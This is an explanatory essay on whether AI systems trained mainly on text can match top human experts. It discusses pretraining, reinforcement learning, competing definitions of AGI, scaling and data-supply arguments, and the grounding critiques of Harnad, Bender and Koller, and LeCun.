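# Whether AI systems trained on text can match top human experts across fields

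## What the question asks and what an expert can do

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large collection of text and uses them to produce new text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Some researchers expect systems that learn mainly from writing to equal the best human experts in most fields of intellectual work. Others hold that much of expertise is never written down, or that people acquire it only by working with things directly and making mistakes. The answer also matters to economists, because several projections of very rapid growth assume that AI of expert quality exists.

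The answer depends on how "trained on text" and "match top experts" are interpreted. Current systems learn from much besides text, and published definitions of expert-level AI differ on which people to use as the standard.

### How a language model is built

Developers begin with pretraining. A program cuts the text collection into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and feeds them to a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then looks up the token that the human author actually wrote and charges a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. For a text of T tokens the average penalty is

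L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

and the program nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers L. If the network gave the right token a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.69; if it gave one in a hundred, about 4.6. Over trillions of tokens, anything that improves the guess pays off. Grammar improves it. So does the fact that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level, and so, in the middle of a proof, does some ability to follow the argument to its next line. Nobody tells the network which of these to learn.

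A pretrained model continues whatever document it is given, so it may follow a question with ten more questions, as in an exam paper. To make it more useful, developers train it further on good answers to sample requests, often written by paid specialists. The model learns to predict these answers by the same method it used in pretraining. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes the later stages of training as mostly selecting among humanlike "personas" that the model learned in pretraining. His remark concerns the model's character and motives and does not settle where its skills come from.

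Reinforcement learning works on a different principle. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure grades each attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring attempts more probable. For mathematics the procedure may check the final answer. For software it may run the code against tests, and for an essay it may rely on a human judge or on another model. In the simplest version, each attempt yᵢ shifts the parameters in proportion to

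(rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log p(yᵢ)

where rᵢ is the score of that attempt, r̄ is the average score over all the attempts, and the last term is the direction in which yᵢ becomes more likely. Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts at a problem and three succeed. Those three become more likely and the other thirteen less. No human wrote the three solutions; people supplied the problem and a way of checking the answer.

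Developers also connect the model to tools. The model writes a command in an agreed format, and a surrounding program carries it out, for example by searching the web, running code or clicking a button. The program then adds the result to the text from which the model continues. This makes testing harder, because testers must decide whether the tools count as part of the system. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, tools included, because companies often keep the inner workings private and the parts may not be cleanly separable. They concede that a system that can search the internet can then answer a history question without remembering any history. At a minimum, they want the human participants to have the same tools.

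### What counts as trained on text

On the strict reading, a text-trained system learns only from public text (web pages, books, published papers and public code). OpenAI's GPT-3 came close to this in 2020. The extended reading also allows practice in software, as in reinforcement learning, and data that experts are paid to write for training. The disembodied reading allows any data, including photographs, sound and video, but the system can't have a body, so it never learns by moving through a room or picking something up.

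A system that satisfies one reading also satisfies any looser one, so its success is evidence for those readings but not for stricter ones. If a system trained on every kind of recorded data still fails at some expert task, taking most of the data away is unlikely to help. The failure therefore also counts against the strict reading, unless the training method or the size of the model caused it.

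This matters because today's leading models satisfy only the looser readings. They learn from images as well as text, and they go through long reinforcement learning. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (material generated by other programs). Little is public beyond such lists. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI news report on the release, lists the training data and methods as "undisclosed". An outsider watching one of these models do expert work cannot tell how much of the skill came from public text, how much from paid specialists and how much from practice, so such successes do not by themselves show that public text is enough.

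The word "body" is also imprecise. Amodei's imagined future system has no physical form, but it can direct experiments and control robots or laboratory equipment through a computer. If the results went back into its training, the system would be learning indirectly from the physical world. It would still count as disembodied, since it senses and moves nothing directly, but it would no longer depend on what people had recorded.

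### Which human beings to compare it with

"Expert" can mean the typical professional in a field or the best person in it, and these are very different standards. A widely used scale, the "Levels of AGI" that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, grades systems by percentile of skilled adults. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system exceeds everyone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) keeps those three percentiles but calls the 99th "Exceptional". Even the 99th percentile is well below a top expert. In a profession of 100,000 people, a thousand are above the 99th percentile and ten thousand are above the 90th, which the scale calls "Expert".

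How much the difference matters depends on the work. In AI research, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from each chosen experiment as the median researcher, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This figure is a judgement informed by a then unpublished evaluation, not a measurement. An AI system can also do well in a field and still trail its few best people. In forecasting, for example, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extrapolated to a score of about 31 for the best AI systems in July 2026, against 36 for the top professional forecasters.

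Another weakness of percentiles is that professions differ in who enters them. The best of two hundred specialists in a rare disease may be less exceptional than the best of several million programmers. To address this, one of the AI Futures Project's definitions treats the median professional as the person who would rank in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, the American university admissions test, had trained for the job. Nobody can run that experiment, but it shows how vague a phrase like "the median professional" is.

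Another standard is the combined best of all fields, which requires a single system to match the best chemist in chemistry, the best tax lawyer in tax law, and the best expert in every other field. No human meets this standard, since even a Nobel laureate in chemistry is usually a layperson in tax law. A system could therefore have a range that no human has ever had by equaling the leading person in every field, without surpassing any of them in their own field. Researchers can collect a human baseline for this standard only by assembling a panel of specialists, who have to talk to one another to combine what they know.

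### The definitions in use

People who forecast or measure expert-level AI use several terms for it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses TED-AI (Top-Expert-Dominating AI), and Amodei prefers "powerful AI". The older term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), covers at least two quite different standards. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI to a well-educated adult, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares it to a very good professional.

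| Term | Human standard | Range of work | Physical ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Not required; the test uses remote jobs |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner | Most relevant fields, plus anything a person can do through a computer | No body; may control equipment remotely |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | One well-educated adult | Ten components of human cognition | Motor skills and touch left out |
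| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 90th-percentile professional | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Left out |

None of these definitions restricts what the system may have learned from, so a machine could meet any of them and it would still be unclear whether a system trained on text can match top human experts.

TED-AI is the closest of the four to the combined best of all fields. The AI Futures Project's test for it is whether the system, if placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI computing power. This test looks easier than the definition, because a system can automate a job by doing it about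 as well as the person who now holds it, and most jobs are not held by top experts. A system of merely good professional quality might therefore pass on the great majority of jobs and still fall well short of the leading people in each field. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) words the idea more strongly, as AI that is "better than top human experts at virtually all tasks", but also describes it as AI that can automate all white-collar work, which looks easier to achieve for the same reason.

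Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes more than being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. The system can also use every interface available to a person working remotely (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet), with more skill than the most capable humans. It completes tasks that take hours, days or weeks without supervision. Its owners can run millions of copies, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. The Nobel comparison is hard to check because the prize is given for a discovery, not a test score. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt translates the description into abilities an observer could look for. Such a system should be able to take over AI research almost entirely. It should also be able to do nearly all the remote scientific work of any one company or laboratory in most fields, and the vast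 majority of remote white-collar jobs.

The same system can meet one standard for general intelligence and fail another, as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes for the large language models of that period. As Johnson summarises their reasoning for the University of California, general intelligence requires breadth and some real depth, but not perfection, mastery of every subject or a body. On their account, frontier models already reach a tier that includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving, so a model of GPT-5's generation passes. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 57% on a scale where 100% means AGI, with zero for storing new memories, so it fails by their standard.

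Oddly, both groups compare the machine with an individual human, but they combine the evidence differently. Hendrycks and colleagues give each of ten abilities a fixed tenth of the score, so brilliance at mathematics cannot make up for a missing memory. Chen and colleagues weigh the evidence as a whole, much as people do when they judge one another. GPT-5 was nowhere near TED-AI. Four months after GPT-5's release, the AI Futures Project still listed TED-AI as a future milestone.

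*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applied a broader version of this exercise to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held up only under definitions that count task performance. It failed under definitions based on psychological testing or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual grades deserve some caution. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, but their higher scores don't resolve which definition to use.

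### What an expert brings to the work

A definition sets how good the system must be, but not what it must be good at. Burnell and colleagues offer the most useful list of those abilities. Their taxonomy draws on psychology and neuroscience and contains ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The taxonomy suits a comparison between people and machines because it covers what a system can accomplish, not how the system does it.

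Burnell and colleagues compare each system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and rate it by the share of that sample it outperforms. This baseline suits the question of top experts less well than their taxonomy does, because leading surgeons and mathematicians are so rare that a sample of a thousand adults would probably contain none. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample will capture the full range of human ability. They also point out that comparing a system with the best person in the sample is statistically unreliable, because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. The taxonomy can therefore supply the abilities, but the standard for a top expert has to come from elsewhere.

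Knowledge is the part of expertise that is easiest to learn from text. The taxonomy places it under semantic memory, with law, medicine and finance among the examples, and textbooks exist to pass it on. But they leave out what practitioners never published, including tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put, or cannot put, into words. The Dreyfus model, which *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites as one of the most influential models of skill, describes five stages from novice to expert. People start by following rules and end by responding to situations intuitively, and intuition is much harder to write down than rules.

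Experts also reason their way to new results. Burnell and colleagues distinguish several kinds of reasoning, including deduction, induction, analogy and inference to the best explanation, and they list the discovery of new knowledge as a form of problem solving. Public text contains a huge number of worked arguments from which a system could learn these patterns, but it includes finished arguments far more often than abandoned drafts. A hypothesis about a new material may also need a measurement that no one has made yet.

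The three readings differ most on perception. The taxonomy covers sight and hearing in detail and treats text as a separate sense, because a model receives tokens directly, whereas a person reads with the eyes or fingertips. (Converting text to tokens loses information, which helps explain why models have had trouble with spelling.) The taxonomy does not develop touch, smell or the sense of temperature, though Burnell and colleagues expect them to help a system designed for cooking or manufacturing. A system that takes in only text can learn what a melanoma looks like from a written description but cannot look at one, while a disembodied system can at least study photographs.

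Long tasks require executive functions, such as planning, keeping a goal in mind and suppressing a habitual response that no longer fits. They also require prospective memory, which is remembering to do something planned at the right time. Manuals and project plans describe how such work should go, but hardly anyone records, hour by hour, how they kept a three-month project going after the plan failed. AI systems may therefore have to learn this through practice in software.

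Learning on the job is a different problem, because no text written in advance contains the quirks of a particular firm's accounts or a particular patient's history. The system has to learn and remember them as it works. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from the material in front of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing in the AI Futures Project's model update, named continual learning and the large amount of data that models need as the two limitations that seemed most plausible to him at the end of 2025. He also thought that developers might work around them with very large stores of notes, regular retraining and lessons pooled from every copy in use. More text would not obviously help, whether or not those workarounds succeed.

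The taxonomy has no separate faculty for judging what is worth doing; the nearest entry is goal setting. Yet this judgement may be what most separates a top expert from a competent one. The AI Futures Project calls the scientific version "research taste", the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Reviews, grant reports and memoirs record many such choices, but mostly the successful ones, and often decades later. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports preliminary results from a group called P-Zero Research that put Anthropic's model Opus 5 level with "expert humans" in research taste. The tasks had checkable outcomes, so they covered the easier part of the problem, and the "expert humans" were not necessarily the best in the world. The result also doesn't show how much of the model's research taste came from public text.

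Experts also have to notice when they are wrong. In the taxonomy this is metacognition, which includes accurately judging one's own confidence, detecting errors and remembering where information came from. Pretraining gives some help, because the penalty described above is lowest on average when the network's stated probabilities match the true frequencies. This rewards accurate uncertainty about the next token, but that differs from uncertainty about whether a diagnosis is right. Public text also records other people's mistakes, and a system can learn the pattern of its own mistakes only from its own attempts.

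Experts have to get much of what they need to know from other people. Doctors take histories, and an engineer may spend a morning finding the one colleague who remembers why a valve was moved. In the taxonomy, this skill comes under social cognition, which includes working out what another person believes and wants, cooperation, negotiation and persuasion. A system trained on text can learn a great deal about this from interviews, letters, court transcripts and novels, although they lose the hesitations and glances that prompt a good interviewer to ask again. People may also tell a trusted colleague things they would not type into a machine. When people are willing to answer, a system that asks good questions can learn things that no document contains.

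## The case that text is enough

The best argument that text is enough starts from pretraining, which penalizes a network for predicting words badly. Those words depend on things outside the text, such as what happened, what follows from what, and what the writer knew and wanted. A network that keeps improving must eventually track these things too. If it tracked them well enough, it could do any written work that the writers could do.

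### From prediction to modelling

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and at the time its chief scientist, gave the best-known version of this argument in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. His example is a detective novel with a tangled plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to announce who the murderer is, and the network has to predict the next token, which is the murderer's name. It can tell from grammar that a name comes next, and it can narrow the list by counting earlier mentions. But to give the right name a high probability in one novel after another, it has to do something equivalent to following the clues. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever says the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text".

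A network could also do moderately well by learning the conventions of the genre, for instance that the obvious suspect is usually innocent. Shortcuts like this are easy to learn and lower the penalty, so anyone making this argument has to explain why training would not stop at them.

The writer Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, offers one, which is that shortcuts run out. Branwen gives rough figures for the error that remains at each stage of learning, in bits per character. (One bit is the cost of a guess between two equally likely options. It equals 0.69 nats, the natural-logarithm units of the pretraining penalty.)

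| What the network has learned | Remaining error, bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter and space is | about 5 |
| Which words exist, and punctuation | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | under 3 |
| Sentences that begin to make sense | about 2 |
| Passages that sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
| (A person guessing the same text) | about 0.7 |

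Most of the improvement in a network's predictions comes from learning spelling and common phrases. What it learns later reduces its average error per character very little. In one of Branwen's examples, Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. Picking "he" or "she" at random adds one bit of error, but the sentence is 73 characters long, so the average rises by only 0.014 bits per character. Longer-range mistakes, such as describing someone as alive and then as dead ten sentences later, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. By the time a network's error approaches a person's, the mistakes left to fix are largely of this kind, and learning more spelling won't fix them.

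Memorising the answers to sums does not work when there is enough data. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in less space than a general procedure for addition would need, so it memorises them early in training. But the internet contains far more sums than that, and a table of them all would be enormous, so eventually the simplest way to predict the data is to learn to add.

Branwen's scaling hypothesis extends this from addition to intelligence in general. It holds that once developers have a network design that works on many kinds of data, they need only make the network larger and train it on a greater amount and variety of data. Sophisticated behaviour will then appear because it is the easiest way to keep predicting well. The main evidence in 2020 was GPT-3, which was 117 times the size of its predecessor and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although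 OpenAI had not trained it to do so. This result bears on the strict reading because GPT-3 learned from little besides public text, but it shows flexible learning and nothing close to expertise.

The overall improvement was also predictable. According to a formula that Branwen took from OpenAI's researchers, a thousand times more computation would lower the loss from about 1.73 to 1.24. Branwen admitted that nobody knew what a model with that loss could do.

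For years, Branwen had found the argument "logically impeccable" but unconvincing. It shows that a network with low enough error would have to be intelligent, but not that any network will reach that level of error. Training might need more text than exists, or networks might only ever learn surface facts. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind about these practical doubts. Critics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun also argue that much of what people know about the physical world is never written down. Sutskever was more guarded than the detective story suggests. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, he disputed the claim that next-token prediction cannot surpass people, but thought it quite likely that AGI would also need other ideas.

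### One reader for every field

A text-trained system can also be trained on far more text than any person could read. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day over fifty years would get through about three billion tokens. GPT-3 trained on roughly 300 billion, about a hundred times as many, and later models have trained on far more.

The same penalty applies to every page, whether a tax ruling or a paper on catalysts, so one set of parameters has to serve all fields. This saves work because fields overlap. Epidemiologists and bankers both use models of exponential growth, and a network that has learned the mathematics from one literature doesn't have to learn it again from the other. A human specialist who changes fields gets some of this benefit too, but has only one career in which to use it. The combined expertise of the best people in every field is therefore a natural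 target for a system trained on text.

The same figures also point to a weakness in the models, because human experts read a tiny fraction as much and so must learn much more from each page. By late 2025, Sutskever was saying in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the field was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research. This weakness matters most at the edge of a specialty. The whole literature on a rare disease may amount to a few thousand papers, which is plenty for a doctor but very little for a model that learns less from each one. Training on other subjects helps only to the extent that the knowledge carries over.

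### How well is well enough?

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, tried to turn the argument into a forecasting method they called the "direct approach". Its forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, but the method gives a precise meaning to "predicting text well enough".

The central quantity is the reducible loss, the gap between a model's average prediction error, L, and the lowest average error any predictor could reach, H. H is above zero because authors are partly unpredictable. For example, nothing earlier in a novel determines what the heroine will call her dog.

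Now imagine a reader who wants to know whether a person or the model wrote a certain text. For each token, this ideal reader knows the probability p that a human author would write it and the probability q that the model would. Each token multiplies the odds in favour of a human author by p/q, so it adds log(p/q) to the logarithm of the odds. Since L is the average of −log q over human-written text, and H is the average of −log p,

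average of log(p/q) = L − H

After n tokens the evidence comes to about n(L − H). A reader who begins undecided and wants odds of R to 1 therefore needs about

n ≈ log R / (L − H)

tokens. For odds of 100 to 1, log R is 4.6 nats. If the gap is 0.01 nats per token, the reader needs about 460 tokens, or roughly a page of print. Halving the gap doubles the length.

To make a forecast, one picks a valuable kind of document and calculates how small the gap must be for a reader to finish it without being sure whether a person or a model wrote it. For a research paper of 10,000 tokens and a reader who counts as sure at odds of 100 to 1, the gap must be below 0.00046. Human readers need more text than an ideal judge to become equally sure, so Barnett and Besiroglu allowed for a larger gap. One then uses scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate loss to computation and data, to calculate how much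 computation is needed to reach that gap.

Epoch presented the result as an upper bound on the computation needed, because a model might do useful work long before its output passed for human. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) makes the same point about programming. If nobody could tell an AI's software project from an expert's, that would show the AI can program, but an AI could be able to program without passing this test. In Epoch's interactive version, AI with dramatic effects on science and growth would probably arrive within several decades if trends continued, though Epoch warned that this was an illustration and not its overall view.

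Two technical gaps make the method less exact than it looks. First, nobody knows H. Researchers estimate it by extending a fitted curve, which may level off above the true limit of the text because a particular training method can improve no further. Second, the formula describes how fast a reader recognises *human* text as human. A reader identifies a model's text as the model's at a different rate, which the training loss does not measure, and a model that has written something odd must then continue from it.

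### Why passing for human is not the same as expertise

A model that reached a tiny gap on ordinary web text would write like the people who produce that text, most of whom are not top experts in anything. The natural fix is to run the test only on work by leading experts, as the programming example does. This helps a lot when the document is itself the achievement. If nobody can tell a model's proof from a leading mathematician's, even after checking every line, then it is as good as the mathematician's.

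Imitating text helps much less when the document reports findings. A perfect imitator of chemistry papers would produce plausible measurements from experiments nobody had run, and a reader with only the text could not tell them from real ones. The model would match the literature without discovering anything. A system with access to a laboratory might close this gap, but it would no longer be relying on text alone.

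The averaging causes a further problem, and Sutskever's own example shows it well. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens and eight suspects, and the clues identify the murderer with certainty. A model that follows every clue pays nothing at the final name. One that guesses blindly among the eight pays log 8, about 2.1 nats. Spread over the whole book, the difference is 0.00002 nats per token. If the two models were otherwise perfect, the ideal reader would need more than two entire novels to be 100 to 1 sure of having caught the one that cannot solve murders. (An ordinary reader would turn to the last page.)

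The same is true of expert judgement. A decisive step in a diagnosis may take up one line of a long case report, and case reports are a small part of what people publish. The average loss therefore gives very little weight to the skills that separate a top expert from a competent one. Branwen draws the opposite lesson from the same arithmetic, that the last fractions of a bit are the most valuable because a model can gain them only through real understanding. Both views are right, because a model would need the expert skills to close the gap completely but could reach a small gap without them. Nobody can say in advance which skills arrive at which loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky making that complaint about OpenAI's recently published figures.

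### The supply of public text

If expert skills depend on the last fractions of a nat of improvement in prediction, reaching them may take much more training text. In the scaling law that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, the part of a model's excess prediction error due to limited data is proportional to the number of training tokens raised to the power −0.28, so halving it takes about twelve times as much text.

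The supply of human-written text is limited. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch, projected that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. In a less pessimistic 2024 revision, they estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to be training on all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

The first of those dates has passed, and prediction has improved faster than before. In November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI measured them on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. With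 that difference of 0.15 nats per token, the later model typically gives the real code about 100 times more probability over 31 tokens, which is perhaps three lines of code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

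These figures come from a small sample of one company's code and cover little of what experts write. Mowshowitz mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts that Ord is right. Still, pretraining has not stopped for lack of text.

One reason is that developers have learned to get more out of the web. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this by pairing each year's best public training recipe with each year's best public text collection, from 2019 to 2025, and training small models on every pair. The better collections cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The collections are almost entirely the same internet, gathered more completely and filtered more carefully over time, so the result bears directly on the strict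 reading. But the models were tiny and the tests were fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text. They also point out that nobody can keep improving a fixed collection forever. They expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall if synthetic data adds little, though they have no particular reason to think it will.

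### What has driven the recent gains

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. He thinks algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He also says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. "Most" may exclude the largest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), notes that the statement would still be true if the Mythos and Fable models had used more.

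Forecasts of a text shortage assumed that training datasets would keep growing along with computation. If better methods can improve the best models without larger training runs, those forecasts are weaker and the same text will last longer. How much longer depends on the size of the models, which Anthropic does not publish. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. With a budget of 10²⁶ operations, a model that uses 500 billion parameters for each token can train on about 33 trillion tokens, a ninth of the estimated stock of text, while a model that uses 50 billion could train on the entire stock.

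Kaplan's emphasis on algorithms may be largely compatible with Patel and Han's emphasis on data. Epoch AI counts both better filtering of training data and changes to the network as software progress, because either one lets a developer reach the same capability with less computation. If Kaplan uses "algorithmic" as broadly, some of the progress Kaplan attributes to algorithms is better use of text.

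Pretraining loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, and the published figures show how large that effect is. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal index, which combines many benchmarks, as reported by 机器之心 (2026) in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
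| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four models at predicting text but ranked third in capability. The other three predicted text about as well as each other, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, and Mowshowitz likewise concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

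A defender of text can accept all of this. Pachocki holds that the other techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from prediction, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, likewise thinks that pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training lets the model use it. On that view, a network like GPT-4o's already had the ability behind o3's extra points. The loss figures can't settle this, because they would be the same if practice had taught o3 something the text never contained. They do count against the strict reading as an account of how developers reached the current frontier, since GPT-4o scored 127 or below with prediction alone and the models that scored higher were also trained through practice.

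## The case that experts know more than their writing contains

A network can learn from text only what leaves some trace there. Critics of the argument from prediction think two important things leave too little: the experience of the world that words depend on, which a text-trained system has never had, and the skills experts don't or can't write down. A person can accept either objection without the other. Harry Collins, for example, a sociologist who has spent decades documenting unwritten skill, thinks a learner can do without most of the bodily experience.

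### Words that lead only to other words

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry defines one string of characters using other strings, all meaningless to the learner, who could look them up forever without connecting any of them to an actual horse or colour. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, where grounding is the connection between words and the things, perceptions or actions they refer to. Scholars who have deciphered ancient scripts from texts alone could rely on a language they already had and on their knowledge of what sort of things people write about.

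Harnad thought that people can learn some words through other words, without direct experience of what they name. A child who can recognise horses and stripes, once told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise a zebra on first seeing one. A modest stock of words grounded in experience can therefore support a huge number of others. Most technical terms, such as "discount rate", name things that can't be directly sensed, so a system with some grounding could in principle learn the rest of an economist's vocabulary by reading. On a strict reading of Harnad's argument, a system trained only on text has no grounded words to start from. Training on captioned photographs would supply some, though Harnad also wanted the system to be able to identify things in the world and act on them.

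The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the point to language models in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages over an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is superb at finding patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and takes the second islander's place. It handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, the octopus can reply with praise, because praise usually followed messages of that kind. But when the islander is facing an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus's imitation fails because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

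Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic form (the marks or sounds) and something outside language, chiefly what the speaker intends to communicate. Text supplies only the form, so they conclude that a system trained on form alone cannot learn meaning. Similarly, they argue that a model trained only on Java source code, with no inputs or outputs, could not learn what a program does when it runs.

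The octopus has no contact with the world, but it has also read almost nothing, and the story does not separate these two handicaps. Two castaways' messages contain little about bears, whereas public text includes bear-safety leaflets, hunting memoirs and the physics of levers. An octopus that had read all this might well give usable advice about the sticks. In a comparison with experts, whether the advice works matters more than whether the octopus means anything by it. Philosophers who deny that models mean anything can accept this. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* opens by calling it unquestionable that these models are highly proficient at producing informative text.

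The octopus argument is still a reason to expect models to struggle with new problems that have no close parallel in the text. But it applies only to the strict reading of "trained on text". Developers now let models run the programs they write and see the results, which Bender and Koller's Java model could not do.

### A four-year-old's data

Yann LeCun objects to text as a source of data. He won the Turing Award for neural networks that process images, and he was Meta's chief AI scientist for twelve years before he left to start AMI Labs (short for advanced machine intelligence). The company had raised over $1 billion by April 2026, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

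AMI is trying to build what LeCun calls a world model, a system that predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. A machine with such a model can predict the results of several actions and choose the one with the best predicted outcome. LeCun told the audience at Brown that almost no current AI agents can predict the results of their actions, and that the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS".

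LeCun does not think developers can fix this by applying next-token prediction to video. That method needs a finite list of options, and nobody can list every possible next frame of a film. When a camera pans across a room, the network cannot predict what will come into view, and if it has to predict every pixel, it produces a blurry average, as he explains in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. His alternative, JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), turns each scene into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary. The network can then learn that a dropped bottle will fall without predicting where each droplet lands.

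LeCun's best-known argument compares quantities of data. In talks he has credited a four-year-old with about 16,000 waking hours and the eyes with about 2 megabytes a second, which gives

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

He estimates that all the text on the internet also comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. By these estimates, a small child has already taken in as much raw data as the largest language model.

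The figure of 10¹⁴ bytes for text looks low. Epoch estimates that there are 300 trillion usable tokens, or about 10¹⁵ bytes at four bytes a token, so 10¹⁴ is closer to one large training set than to the whole supply. The main difficulty, though, is that bytes measure how much storage a signal takes up, and one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next. A child who stares at the ceiling for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes by LeCun's count, as much as 14,000 novels of half a megabyte each, but learns very little from it.

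LeCun accepts that video is redundant but, in The Next Web's account, says it is also dense with information about how the world works, and that children learn gravity and motion from it without anyone labelling anything. This is a fair answer, but it replaces the comparison of bytes with the question of how much a learner can extract from each source, and for what purpose. Children blind from birth receive none of the visual data, and some of them grow up to be lawyers and mathematicians. Their success suggests that the 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data are not what makes an expert, though it doesn't show that text is enough, because these children still have hearing, touch and movement.

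LeCun's research gives another reason to doubt that hours of vision are the right measure. The video model V-JEPA 2, described in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, trained on over a million hours of internet video, more than sixty times as long as the four-year-old in LeCun's comparison has been awake. LeCun still says that no machine can do what a house cat can.

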